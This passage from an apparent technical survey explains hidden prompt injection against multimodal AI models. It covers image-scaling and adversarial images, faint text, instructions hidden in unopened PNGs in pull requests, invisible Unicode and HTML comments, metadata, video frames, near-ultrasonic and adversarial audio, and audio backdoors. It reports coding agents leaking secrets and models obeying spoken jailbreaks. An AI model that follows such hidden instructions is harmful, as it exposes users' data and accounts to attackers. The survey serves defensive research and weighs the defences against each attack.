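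They do not trust developers to solve the problem by choosing the least vulnerable resizing method. *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, by contrast, calls the defences trivial for anyone who knows about the threat. Both views can be right, because averaging works but a picture may pass through a browser, a phone app and a provider's server, and the developer may control only one of them. If an earlier program has already shrunk the picture with a vulnerable method, the hidden text is part of the picture by the time the developer's program receives it. A Black Hat Europe talk of the same title (2025) extended the idea to dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots, and to changes that software makes to audio.

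### Patterns that steer a model without words

In 2023, researchers showed that an image or sound could direct a multimodal model without containing any readable or audible instruction. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, started with an ordinary picture or recording x and searched for a small change δ that would make a chosen reply y as likely as possible. If q is the user's question, they minimised

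−log P(y | x + δ, q)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the reply. This is a white-box attack, because the calculation needs the model's parameters.

The researchers could make a model give a particular answer once, and they could also influence the rest of the conversation by making its first reply contain an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate from then on. Because the model processes its earlier replies along with each new message, it kept following the instruction, which appeared to be its own. The work was a proof of concept on two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT.

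In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) measured how often such attacks succeed. They trained small changes to images that made LLaVA produce a chosen text, leak the contents of its conversation, override its safety training or answer as if a false statement were true, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. All four kinds of attack worked more than 80 per cent of the time.

Both teams had the parameters of the models they attacked, which left open whether the same images would work on a closed model. Later results depend on what the attacker wants. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, optimized images to override safety training and tested them on more than 40 open models. The images worked on the models they were optimized on but hardly ever on others, even when two models shared an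 image encoder or a language model. They transferred partly, and only between near-copies, such as two versions of one model from different points in its training.

In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had the easier goal of making a model describe one picture as if it showed another. They changed the first picture so that several public image encoders would give it features similar to those of the second. The attack had a success rate above 90 per cent on closed models including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1, all three of which are now old.

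An attacker without access to a closed model has a good chance of making it misjudge what a picture shows, but a poor chance of making it obey a command encoded as a pattern. Different encoders probably learn similar representations of a dog, while whether a pattern produces a particular sentence depends on the details of the individual model. To make a closed model follow instructions, an attacker will usually do better with real words, which any capable model can read.

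### Text too faint for people to notice

Hidden instructions can also work when the text is faintly visible. In October 2025, Brave, which makes a web browser, reported that assistants built into other browsers followed instructions its researchers had placed in web pages in almost unnoticeable colours. In the test on Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, the text was faint light blue on a yellow background. When the user took a screenshot of the page and asked a question about it, the assistant also read the hidden instructions.

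Software receives colours as numbers, so a slight but consistent difference along a letter's strokes can be enough for it to recognise the letter. People rely heavily on differences in brightness to read small text. By the standard formula for screens, green contributes about 72 per cent of perceived brightness, red about 21 per cent and blue only about 7 per cent. Text that differs from its background mainly in blue is therefore hard for people to read, even when the difference in colour values is large.

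In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Willison quotes Brave's conclusion that the problem affects AI browsers in general. These browsers act with the user's logins, so asking one to summarise a Reddit post could let an attacker take money or private data. Brave, which competes with Comet, showed that Comet's assistant accepts hidden text, but not how often such text appears on real websites.

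Anti-aliasing does nothing here, because the faint letters are in the picture at every size. Showing the user what the model receives does not help much, since the user has already looked at that picture and missed the text. The product could extract all the text it finds and display it in ordinary black letters, or increase the picture's contrast before showing it.

### A picture that nobody opened

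In July 2026, Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri-Kansas City kept instructions hidden from programmers in an even simpler way. They put the instructions in a PNG image and relied on reviewers not opening it. They called the attack Ghostcommit and published it under the title *We put the exploit in a picture. The AI code reviewer never opened it.*

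NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes an attack in two stages. The attacker first proposes a change to a software project (a pull request) that adds a file of conventions for AI coding assistants. This file refers to the image. Human reviewers see only that the change includes an image file, and AI reviewers such as Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit skip images by default. If someone accepts the change, the files stay in the project.

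Later, a programmer asks a coding assistant for routine work. The assistant reads the conventions, opens the image and follows the instructions in it. It encodes passwords and access keys from a private file as a list of numbers and puts the list in the new code. Programs that search code for leaked passwords do not turn such numbers back into text. Once the programmer publishes the code, the attacker can decode the list.

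The researchers also examined 6,480 recent pull requests in 300 of the most active public projects. Of those accepted, 73 per cent had received no substantive review from a person or a program. An attacker would still need someone to accept the change, but often nobody would look at it closely first.

The coding tool made a large difference to whether secrets leaked. According to the software company Hyrax (2026), the group tested eleven combinations of tools and models. Cursor leaked the whole private file with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Composer-2 and GPT-5.5. Google's Antigravity leaked secrets with Sonnet, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Code refused with Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7.

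Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) concludes that the tool mattered more than the model, because Sonnet obeyed the image's instructions in two tools and refused them in the third. The comparison is convincing for Sonnet, but it does not show what made the difference, because the tools give the model different instructions, load different files and grant different permissions. A single refusal is also weak evidence of how a tool would respond to differently worded instructions.

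The model reads this text in the normal way, so shrinking, compressing or re-encoding the image does not stop the attack if the letters stay legible. Reviewers could open the images, or a program could extract the text from them and check it along with the code. Malwarebytes also advises restricting access to secrets and watching for agents that try to read them.

### Characters and comments that nobody sees

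Text files can hide words without any image. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes invisible "tag" characters that correspond to the letters, digits and punctuation of English text. A sentence written in them takes up no space on the screen, but a model that has learned the correspondence can read it from the file. Zero-width characters can also encode a message, and other control characters can change the order in which text appears.

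In August 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that Google's coding agent Jules followed instructions written in invisible characters. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison attributes this to Gemini, the model Jules runs on. The weakness could therefore affect other products that use Gemini, unless they remove the characters first.

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched two million popular projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software, for hidden text addressed to AI agents. They checked each project's README, the file that introduces it to visitors. They found invisible characters in 1,777 of these files and decoded every case by hand. Almost all were harmless, such as parts of emoji or the spacing characters that Persian and Arabic need. Only one contained an instruction for an agent reading the file, which was to praise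 a certain contributor's work.

Of the 107 projects whose README files contained hidden text for AI agents, 105 used HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source that browsers do not display. Nakibly and Babo also searched about 143 million bug reports, pull requests and comments, but only for HTML comments. They found that invisible characters are rare in README files, but did not measure how common they are in bug reports, where outsiders can write and most attacks take place.

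In those 143 million items, the researchers confirmed 2,281 cases of hidden text for AI agents. Only 43 were attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. Two thirds were notes from projects to their own agents, for instance to claim a task so that another agent would leave it alone. The rest were instructions that restricted what agents could do or how they should write, such as requests to review code in Japanese.

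The attacks were rare, but more than half addressed a particular agent that the project used, and one in five named that agent's tools or output fields, so the attacker had studied how it worked. In July 2026, someone filed what looked like an ordinary bug report about Google's Gemini CLI. A hidden comment in the report instructed the agent that looks for duplicate reports to copy an access token to a place from which later steps might publish it. Of the 43 attacks, 19 aimed to steal secrets, 16 to use the agent for a side job, and 8 to make it give a false verdict, such as marking a report as safe.

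Nakibly and Babo then replayed the attacks offline against five models standing in for the targeted agents. One small, fast model carried out 19 per cent of them. When the researchers removed the HTML comments first, no model carried out any. This is unusually clear evidence for a defence, but it covers only attacks written without that defence in mind. An attacker who knew about it could hide the instructions in invisible characters or an image instead.

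### Metadata, transparency and video frames

Files also carry metadata, which is information about the file itself. A photograph's metadata may include a caption, a location and the name of the camera, and a music file's may include the title and performer. An attacker can write an instruction into any field that accepts text. A model's image encoder receives only pixels, so an instruction in a photograph's metadata reaches the model only if the software copies the metadata into the prompt as text or an agent opens the file with a tool that prints it. A photograph that is harmless in a chat program can therefore be risky for an agent that organises files.

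A picture's transparency can cause a mismatch too. Each pixel of a PNG file may have a colour c and an opacity α between 0 and 1. A viewer blends the colour with the background b and displays

α · c + (1 − α) · b

A black pixel (value 0) with an opacity of 0.02 on a white background (value 255) looks almost white, with a value of about 250. If the model's front end discards the opacity, the model receives a black pixel. Software can avoid this mismatch by blending the picture with a fixed background once and giving the result to both the user and the model.

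Many models cannot process every frame of a video, so their software selects a few. A program that takes one frame each second from a video running at 30 frames a second skips 29 out of every 30. An attacker who knows which frames it takes can put a message in them, and the message will reach the model every time. The nearest-neighbour attack works the same way on images, using selected pixels instead of selected frames. Each frame lasts only a thirtieth of a second, so a viewer might notice a flicker but could hardly read a sentence.

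Without knowing the timing, an attacker who inserts one frame has a 1 in 30 chance that the program selects it. With 20 frames inserted at random, independently chosen moments, the chance that it selects at least one is

1 − (29/30)²⁰ ≈ 49 per cent

Selecting frames at unpredictable moments makes the attack considerably harder, because the attacker would have to insert many hidden frames, and twenty flashes in a short clip would be conspicuous. This is inferred from how frame selection works, which is weaker evidence than a demonstration on a commercial assistant. A hidden frame could contain readable text or a calculated pattern, so checking only for text would not be enough.

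### Matching the defence to the attack

| What the file hides | How it affects the model | What exposes or removes it | What leaves it intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that appears when the picture shrinks | Model reads it | Averaging; showing the shrunken picture | Removing metadata |
| Calculated pattern | Pattern steers the model | Re-encoding, sometimes | Searching for text; showing the picture |
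| Very faint text | Model reads it | Extracting the text and displaying it clearly | Averaging; showing the picture |
| Legible text in an unopened image | Model reads it | Opening the image; extracting its text | Averaging; re-encoding |
| Invisible characters and HTML comments | Model reads them | Removing them from the source text | Checking the displayed page |
| Text in metadata | Model reads it, if software passes it on | Removing metadata | Looking at the picture |
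| Brief video frame | Text or pattern | Showing the selected frames; comparing neighbouring frames | Watching the video at normal speed |

Showing the user the model's exact input works only if the program takes the preview after the last change to the file. If an app shows a preview and a server then shrinks the picture again, the model may receive something the user never saw. A preview also needs someone to look at it, and nobody does when an agent processes hundreds of images overnight, so software has to compare the versions or extract the text.

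Re-encoding means unpacking a file and saving it again, often with compression. JPEG compression discards much of the finest detail, including the isolated dots of a scaling attack, so it can weaken the hidden picture if it is applied before the image is shrunk. Compression after shrinking has almost no effect, because the letters are by then large and clear. Compression may also disrupt a calculated pattern, but an attacker who expects it can include it in the calculation and look for a pattern that survives.

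Re-encoding also removes metadata if the software does not copy it into the new file. Cameras often store a picture's orientation in the metadata, so developers should apply any needed rotation first, or the model might receive the picture sideways.

Removing every invisible character would damage legitimate text. Persian spelling uses a zero-width character, and the flag emoji of Scotland and Wales contain tag characters. A filter can keep these recognised uses and delete all other tag characters, so attackers cannot use them to spell out a sentence.

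Removing all HTML comments does more harm to projects whose agents use them to communicate, because it cuts off that channel. On GitHub, the rate of such messages in new bug reports and pull requests rose fivefold between June and September 2026. Keeping the channel is also risky, because anyone who can comment can imitate the messages. Nakibly and Babo found 47 messages that recorded an approval or a skipped check, which an attacker might want to forge. They saw no attack that copied a project's real messages, and they did not test whether agents check who wrote a message. A project that wants to keep the channel could accept these messages only from accounts it trusts and remove all other HTML comments before its agents read the page.

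## Near-ultrasonic prompts to language models, 2021 to 2026

Speech sent across a room as ultrasound loses some words on the way, while a hidden comment in a file reaches a language model intact. Commands to the voice assistants of 2017 could be just a few words, such as "turn on airplane mode", which the assistants matched to a limited set of actions. An instruction that changes how a language model behaves often takes several sentences.

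Longer messages are less likely to arrive without errors. If each word has an independent 98 per cent chance of arriving intact, a four-word command arrives complete about 92 per cent of the time (0.98⁴), but a hundred-word prompt only about 13 per cent of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰). The DolphinAttack tests counted a single wrong word as a failure, but a language model can usually follow a paragraph with two or three wrong words, so a long hidden prompt can still work when some words are lost or changed.

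### Commands from the victim's own loudspeaker

Most ultrasonic attacks up to 2020 needed special equipment near the victim. In 2023, Xia, Chen and Xu, in *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)*, avoided this need by using frequencies between 16 and 22 kHz, which ordinary loudspeakers can play. The attacker puts the signal in a video, an app or a web page, and the victim's own phone or computer plays it. *DolphinAttack* had suggested something similar but not demonstrated it. According to Xia and colleagues, CapSpeaker, a 2021 attack that made capacitors emit ultrasound, had a range of only about 10 centimetres.

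The usable band is narrow. Siri needed speech frequencies up to 6 kHz before it would respond, and amplitude modulation places one copy of the speech above the carrier and a mirror image below it, so the signal takes up 12 kHz. Only 6 kHz was available. Xia and colleagues therefore transmitted just one of the two copies, a method called single-sideband modulation. The microphone still recovers the command m(t). If m̂(t) is the same speech with every frequency shifted by a quarter of a cycle, the squared term leaves the following after filtering:

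B/2 + B · m(t) + (B/2) · (m(t)² + m̂(t)²)

The first two parts are the same as with ordinary amplitude modulation, but the residue differs. For a single tone of strength a, m is a · cos(2πft) and m̂ is a · sin(2πft), so their squares add to a², with no false overtone. Xia and colleagues argue that a signal like theirs can evade earlier software detectors. But a² still rises and falls with the loudness of the voice, so by this formula at least one of the traces Roy and colleagues looked for, the extra energy near 0 Hz, should remain.

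In the first version of the attack, a device's loudspeaker sends a command to the assistant on the same device. Assistants mute or lower the loudspeaker once they recognise their wake word, so the command has to finish before that happens. Over 100 trials on each of four assistants, the shortest delay before the loudspeaker was muted or lowered was 0.77 seconds. (TechSpot's *New ultrasonic attacks can issue malicious commands to voice assistants* misreports this as 77 milliseconds.) Four words fit into that time if spoken at about twice the normal pace. "Turn down the volume" worked in English, Spanish, Chinese and French, but a short text message that fitted in English was too long in Spanish.

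In the second version, one device attacks another, so this limit does not apply because the assistant cannot mute the other device's loudspeaker. This version worked on 16 of the 17 devices tested, compared with 10 for the first. Xia and colleagues report a maximum range of 4.6 metres. As in SurfingAttack, a first command could usually turn down the assistant's replies. Lowering the volume also weakens the attack when the signal comes from the same device, except on iPhones, where Siri's replies have a separate volume setting.

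Only the iPhone 6 Plus resisted both versions, and it had also barely responded to DolphinAttack. Xia and colleagues traced this to its amplifier, which strengthened the signal less than the iPhone X's did. As a result, the 6 Plus stayed linear, with output proportional to input, up to 115 decibels, compared with about 73 for the iPhone X. The low gain also made the phone worse at recognising quiet speech. When the team played a command at the level of a soft voice, the 6 Plus recognised it half the time from 10 centimetres and never from 20, while the iPhone X and XR recognised it every time from 50. Lowering the gain is therefore a poor defence. Widening an amplifier's linear range without lowering its gain might avoid the problem, though Xia and colleagues did not test this.

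### Changing a command while the user speaks

NUIT assumes that nobody is using the target device. *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) targets a device in use, when a lit screen or a spoken reply would seem normal. An ordinary ultrasonic command fails in this setting because the user's voice interferes with it. A commercial recogniser's character error rate was about 11 per cent when the command was played alone, but up to 96 per cent when someone spoke at the same time, even though the ultrasound was at least 20 decibels louder than the voice.

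The VRIFLE system transmits a calculated sound instead of a spoken command. When this sound mixes with the user's speech, the recogniser produces the attacker's phrase, such as "open the door". A second sound makes the recogniser produce no text. The attacker can play one after the other to replace the start of the user's sentence and erase the rest, along with any attempt to correct the mistake. The attacker can also record the user's command and send it to the assistant by ultrasound afterwards, so that the user gets the expected result and has less reason to be suspicious.

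The attacker does not know in advance what the user will say, so one sound has to work with many sentences. Li and colleagues searched for a sound δ that minimises the average value of

L(f(x + h ∗ δ + n), y)

Here x is a randomly chosen user sentence, h describes how the ultrasonic channel changes δ, and n is the noise the carrier causes in the microphone. The recogniser f turns the mixture into text, and L measures how far that text is from the target y. The team also varied the timing and loudness of the user's speech.

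Attacks that add audible sound must keep δ faint so that people do not notice it, but ultrasonic attacks do not have this restriction. In simulation, the team changed 649 of 29,150 unfamiliar recordings into the target phrase when it limited δ to a fifth of the full range, and 18,946 when it removed the limit. The silencing sound worked on 27,531.

The term h was difficult to model. For audible sound, engineers can measure a room's echoes once and predict what a microphone will record, but this fails for ultrasound because the microphone's response is nonlinear. Moving the source by 3 centimetres also changed the recording noticeably. Li and colleagues spent about eight minutes measuring the response and the carrier noise from 25 angles, then sampled these measurements at random during the search. In a real room, sounds calculated without a model of the channel succeeded in none of 120 attempts.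 Sounds calculated with a crude model that only removed high frequencies succeeded 26 times, and those calculated with the full model succeeded 120 times.

With custom ultrasonic equipment, VRIFLE worked every time from up to 9 metres and 89 per cent of the time from 10. With an ordinary loudspeaker, its range was only about 20 centimetres. A sound calculated for one phone worked 94 per cent of the time on another phone model, but only 32 per cent of the time on an iPhone 14 Pro. The attack also requires the parameters of the speech recogniser, which was DeepSpeech2, a design from the mid-2010s. Li and colleagues consider attacking without those parameters an unsolved problem. Many assistants built on language models first turn speech into text, so an altered transcript would mislead them too, but producing one would require access to the recogniser or a very close copy.

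In tests, VRIFLE evaded defences more often when the attack took them into account. A filter that kept only frequencies between 50 Hz and 3 kHz cut its success rate to 12 per cent, but the rate rose to 79 per cent when Li and colleagues included the filter in calculating the attack sound. The filter also raised the recogniser's character error rate on normal speech from 11 to 41 per cent. Roy and colleagues' detector classified only 45 per cent of VRIFLE recordings correctly, and 31 per cent once the attack took it into account. The attack sound still had some excess energy below 50 Hz, but it lacked other features of a hidden voice that the detector relies on.

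### Compensating for the channel in advance

*Sirens' Whisper*, released in March 2026 and later published at the peer-reviewed conference USENIX Security, describes SWhisper, a system for sending long prompts to language models through ordinary loudspeakers. Like NUIT, it uses the band from 17 to 22 kHz and single-sideband modulation. It also changes the speech before transmission so that distortion along the way brings it closer to what the attacker intended. The attacker does not need the parameters of the speech recogniser or the target model.

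To measure the distortion, the researchers played test tones one at a time over near-ultrasound and recorded them with ordinary microphones in different surroundings. Each recording showed how strongly the microphone picked up the tone and which false tones appeared with it. The researchers averaged these results into a matrix, M. If x lists the strengths of the frequencies in the speech to be transmitted, Mx predicts the strengths of the frequencies in the recording.

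Reversing M should in principle give the right x for any target speech t. But suppose the channel passes one frequency at a hundredth of its original strength. The attacker would have to boost it a hundredfold, which would also magnify any error in the measurement a hundredfold. SWhisper therefore uses a standard compromise and looks for the x that minimises

‖Mx − t‖² + λ‖x‖²

The first term measures the mismatch between the predicted recording and the target. The second term grows with the strength of the transmitted signal, which discourages extreme boosts, and λ sets the balance between the two. Frequencies that the channel almost blocks stay weak in the recording, while the others come close to the target. Because M is an average over several devices, the attacker does not have to measure the victim's phone, but the match is less exact than it could be if they did.

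The linear model Mx only approximates the physics. Doubling x doubles Mx but quadruples the squared residue in a real recording. Single-tone tests also cannot show how two tones in the same speech mix. Both errors should be small when the modulation is weak.

The experiments do not show how much the compensation helps. The researchers removed parts of the prompt to measure their effect but did not send the same speech without compensation. VRIFLE failed completely without a model of the channel, though its calculated sounds are probably more fragile than ordinary speech. DolphinAttack's commands worked without compensation.

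### Where the commercial scores came from

The team tested whether models would answer requests they ought to refuse, using spoken jailbreaks written to be short and easy to transcribe. It sent 50 such requests from a loudspeaker to an iPhone 14 Pro 1 metre away in a quiet room. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, graded the replies. The non-refusal score is the share of requests the target model did not refuse. A second score also measures how specific and convincing the replies were, with a refusal counting as zero.

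GLM-4-Air had the highest non-refusal score of the commercial models, at 0.94, or 47 of 50 requests. The team describes GLM-4-Air, DeepSeek and Grok-4 as voice-enabled, but it did not test the companies' own voice products. Instead, it transcribed the recordings with Alibaba Cloud's speech recogniser and gave these models the transcripts. A company's own product would use its own recogniser, and possibly noise suppression or other processing that could weaken the hidden speech. GLM-4-Voice and Qwen-Omni-Turbo received the audio directly.

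| Model | Input to the model | Best non-refusal score | Best score for specific, convincing replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Air | Alibaba Cloud transcript | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek | Alibaba Cloud transcript | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Grok-4 | Alibaba Cloud transcript | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| GLM-4-Voice | Audio | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | Audio | 0.58 | 0.50 |

The results from the two audio-native models are the more direct evidence that a hidden prompt can affect a model that takes sound as input. These results differ greatly between the two models. The team tested both only in the quiet room at 1 metre, so it is unclear how they would respond to a noisier or more distant recording.

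Most of these scores depend on the prompt and the model's safety training, neither of which involves ultrasound. The team also gave the prompts to four open models as plain text. For the results in the table, each model received prompts prepared with access to its own parameters.

| Model | Non-refusal score, plain text | Non-refusal score, near-ultrasound and transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 0.96 |
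| Gemma 3 4B | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The scores are about the same either way, so sending the prompts over this channel made little difference. Earlier jailbreak methods sent over the same channel scored from 0 to 0.82 on the three commercial models. One method reached 0.82 on both DeepSeek and Grok-4, slightly above SWhisper's own prompts. The worst methods used text that is hard to pronounce, and the recogniser got most of the words wrong.

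The share of words transcribed wrongly is a better measure of the channel. It was between 2.1 and 4.3 per cent with recorded office, restaurant, park or street noise at 50 and 60 decibels. A hundred-word prompt would therefore contain two to four errors, which a language model can usually tolerate. This low error rate is SWhisper's most important result, because the channel could carry other instructions just as accurately.

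Inaudible instructions that make an assistant misuse its access to email or files are a greater concern than jailbreaks, because an attacker would gain more from them. Someone who wants a forbidden answer can type the request, and sending it inaudibly to another person's assistant might reveal the attack when the assistant speaks its reply. The team argues that its channel would support attacks that misuse email or files, but it tested only jailbreaks.

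### Distance, noise and recording devices

Grok-4's non-refusal score fell from 0.78 at 1 metre to 0.76 at 4 metres, a difference of one request. In the noise tests it stayed between 0.72 and 0.78. It was 0.78 with both the iPhone and a separate commercial microphone, and 0.68 with a Redmi Note 12 phone. The three devices did not rank in the same order for other models.

DeepSeek's score fell further with distance, from 0.86 at 1 metre to 0.72. But in the main experiment, DeepSeek scored 0.78 at 1 metre with the same phone and method of preparing the prompts. Because two runs of much the same test differed by 0.08, small differences between distances or devices are weak evidence that either affects the score.

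The small effect of distance is surprising, because at four times the distance the recovered speech should be only about a sixteenth as strong if the loudspeaker stays at the same volume. The team reports a level of about 70 decibels at 1 metre, which would fall to about 58 decibels at 4 metres. Even the level at 1 metre is slightly below the one at which Xia and colleagues found an iPhone X becoming noticeably nonlinear. The newer phone may respond differently, or the sound-level meter may have underestimated such high frequencies. Measuring the strength of the recovered speech at each distance would help settle the question.

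### The listening study

The team asked 32 people aged 21 to 63 to distinguish recordings with a hidden prompt from recordings without one. Each participant sat about a metre from a loudspeaker and listened to two labelled samples with the same background sound, one of which also contained the near-ultrasonic signal. They then matched a third sample to one of the two. Guessing would be right half the time.

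Average accuracy was between 47.5 and 52.5 per cent across five backgrounds (quiet, office, restaurant, park and street), and it never differed significantly from guessing. Participants also compared the two labelled samples and gave average ratings of at least 4.92 out of 5, where 5 meant indistinguishable.

This is good evidence that most adults would not notice the signal under these conditions, but it does not rule out a small effect. The reported statistics suggest about 200 answers for each background, so an average of 52.5 per cent is compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 59 per cent. One or two people could also have heard the signal clearly without changing the average much. The study included no children, who tend to hear high frequencies better. Even the "quiet" condition included a background recording, so a faint noise from the loudspeaker might be easier to notice in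 a silent room.

### A detector needs evidence that the device may remove

Near-ultrasonic attacks may be easier to detect than attacks at higher frequencies. A microphone's filter typically starts to remove sound at about 20 kHz, so much of the original signal may remain in the recording along with the recovered speech. Xia and colleagues proposed checking whether sound above 16 kHz rises and falls with the speech, as it does in an attack but should not in a genuine recording. The check made no errors in simulations, but the team could not test it on real assistants because it lacked access to their software.

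The SWhisper researchers looked for the same evidence in recordings from their three devices. The Redmi Note 12 preserved it. The iPhone 14 Pro and the separate microphone filtered it out but kept the recovered speech, so a detector that compares the two would fail on their recordings. Three devices are too few to estimate how common this filtering is, but the iPhone result shows that developers cannot rely on the check for every phone. If the microphone's own circuits do the filtering, even the manufacturer's software never receives the evidence.

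Liu and colleagues designed an 18 kHz jammer that does not depend on evidence of the attack surviving in the recording. Against a 20 kHz attack carrier, its interference would fall around 2 kHz, in the middle of the speech range, so it should in principle work particularly well against near-ultrasonic attacks. They tested it on wake words and short commands. A language model might still understand a long prompt after losing part of it, so the jammer would need to be tested separately against long prompts.

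Filters that check the transcript for harmful requests can also stop some jailbreaks, regardless of how the words reached the model. They are less suited to catching an instruction that is harmless in itself, such as a request to forward a message, because the transcript does not show that the instruction came from someone other than the user.

The SWhisper team says it notified the affected companies before publication. It has released its prompts, example recordings and saved results, but withheld the code that produces the near-ultrasonic signal. Other researchers can use this material to check the reported scores, but they would have to recreate the withheld code to repeat the acoustic experiment. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published replication and no public response from the companies.

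## Instructions hidden inside audible recordings, 2018 to 2026

An attacker can hide instructions in an ordinary recording, such as a song or a podcast, by changing it within the audible range. Unlike a near-ultrasonic prompt, the hidden signal does not need a microphone to turn it into speech. But the attacker has to calculate the change, which usually requires the parameters of the target model or a closely related one.

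### How many tiny changes add up

The attacker searches for a small change δ to the recording that makes a chosen text y as likely as possible, while keeping every sample of δ between −ε and ε so that the change stays quiet. A program calculates how slightly increasing each sample would affect the likelihood of y, adjusts each sample in the direction that makes y more likely, and repeats this many times. Bagdasaryan and colleagues later used the same calculation against multimodal models.

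Small nudges can have a large effect because a recording has so many samples. Four seconds at 16,000 samples a second contain 64,000 of them. If the log-probability of y rises by gᵢ for each unit added to sample i, the total gain is roughly the sum of gᵢ · δᵢ. It is largest when every δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. Suppose all the gᵢ have the same size g, and ε is a hundredth of full scale. The gain is then

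0.01 · 64,000 · g = 640g

Random noise of the same strength has the wrong sign about half the time, so most of its effects cancel out. Its typical effect is 0.01 · √64,000 · g, or about 2.5g, about 250 times smaller than that of the calculated noise. Real models are not linear, so this is only a rough guide, but it explains how a calculated hiss can change a transcript when ordinary hiss of the same loudness does not.

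Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, used this kind of calculation against DeepSpeech, an open speech recogniser. (An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model go wrong.) They could make DeepSpeech transcribe any phrase they chose, whereas the best earlier attack could only produce phrases that sounded similar to the original. They could also make it transcribe speech from a piece of music, or transcribe nothing from a recording of someone talking.

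People could often hear these changes. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, describes the sound Carlini and Wagner added as inaudible because they capped its loudness at every moment. But Qin, Carlini and colleagues wrote in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) that people could easily identify the changes in the targeted attacks of the time. Their account is more credible because Carlini worked on both attacks.

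According to *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (2019), the examples also took several hours each to produce, and most stopped working when someone added random noise too faint to hear. A search that minimises loudness tends to stop once the recogniser scores the attacker's phrase only slightly above the alternatives, so even a weak disturbance can make the attack fail.

### Songs and masking

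Playing such a recording through a loudspeaker distorts it far more than faint noise does. *CommanderSong* (2018) describes a way to embed commands in songs that accounts for the expected loudspeaker noise and receiver distortion. The researchers considered these a bigger obstacle than background noise in a home or office. They left out noisier places, where a recogniser might miss even a normal command. Their noise model depended on the equipment, although they report that the songs worked with several loudspeakers and receivers.

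A song also helps hide the change through masking. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, including those just before or after it. Psychoacoustic hiding uses this effect deliberately. A program uses the original recording to calculate a threshold θ(t, f), the loudest extra sound that would go unnoticed at time t and frequency f. The search then penalises δ only where it exceeds this threshold, instead of holding it to the same limit everywhere. The change can therefore be fairly strong beneath a loud vowel or drumbeat but must be almost absent during a pause.

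With this method, Qin and colleagues made a recogniser produce any full sentence they chose, with a 100 per cent success rate. A study with human listeners confirmed that the changes were effectively imperceptible. The team also produced versions that withstood simulated room distortion, but did not show that these worked in a real room.

A defender can remove a masked signal by calculating the same threshold and deleting everything below it, much as MP3 compression discards sound that listeners would not miss. This deletes the attacker's inaudible signal but leaves normal speech sounding the same. Chen and colleagues left psychoacoustic hiding out of their 2026 comparison because earlier work had shown that simple filtering easily removes it.

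It also worked only when the attacker had the recogniser's parameters. Xu, Zhu and Yang (2022), in *Disappeared Command*, explain why a change that works on unfamiliar recognisers is usually easier to hear. A very faint change exploits peculiarities of one model, whereas a change that works on several models has to keep the features of the command that people also recognise.

The three researchers, at the Chinese technology company Tencent, therefore reversed the usual order. They first calculated a sound that a local recogniser transcribed as the command, then searched for music that would mask it. Without music, the sounds worked 81.57 per cent of the time on commercial speech services from iFlytek, Tencent and Baidu. Adding the masking music lowered the success rate to 69.27 per cent. Most volunteers could not make out the command even when they could adjust the volume. The attack needed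 no contact with the target services beforehand. Listeners could still hear the music, so the attack suits a setting where music is expected.

### One noise for many recordings

The early attacks altered one recording at a time. A noise meant to disrupt people's conversations with an assistant has to work with many different sentences, as VRIFLE's ultrasonic sounds do. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) tested such noise on Qwen2-Audio, an open audio-language model, in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*. The model's encoder is based on Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, so an attack on the encoder might also affect other products built on Whisper.

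They searched for a noise δ that moves the encoder's output E as far as possible from its normal value, by maximising

‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖

over 100 clips of speech. This is much faster than calculating through the whole language model. The noise then went into 2,000 clips that the model had to transcribe. At the quieter of two settings, the word error rate was 28 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for random noise of similar strength. The share of clips that left the model unusually uncertain rose from about 6 to 15 per cent. This is a real effect but a modest one, far from the 250-fold advantage in the simple calculation above. A noise that must work with every recording can't exploit the exact values of any one of them.

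The researchers had more control when nobody was speaking. They calculated two- and four-second noises to make Qwen2-Audio output its wake phrase, alone or followed by an instruction to delete calendar events or send money. Each noise produced the exact text in all ten attempts. The model only wrote the text and had no connection to a calendar or bank account. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that this was a basic test, without the wake-word detector or password check a real assistant might have.

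To make the attacks work through a loudspeaker, the researchers repeated the search while shifting the noise in time, adding other noise, and blanking out random parts of its spectrum. They report that both kinds of attack also worked over the air. The attacks were white-box, so they provide little evidence about models whose parameters are secret.

### Triggers planted during training

An attacker who can influence a model's training can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that lets the model behave normally until a particular feature, the trigger, appears in its input. The attacker then does not need to calculate a precise change for each recording. The trigger can be a faint sound or background noise that nobody finds suspicious. It could even be ultrasonic if the model's sampling rate were high enough. *Hidden in the Noise* (2025) investigates backdoors that acoustic patterns trigger in audio-language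 models.

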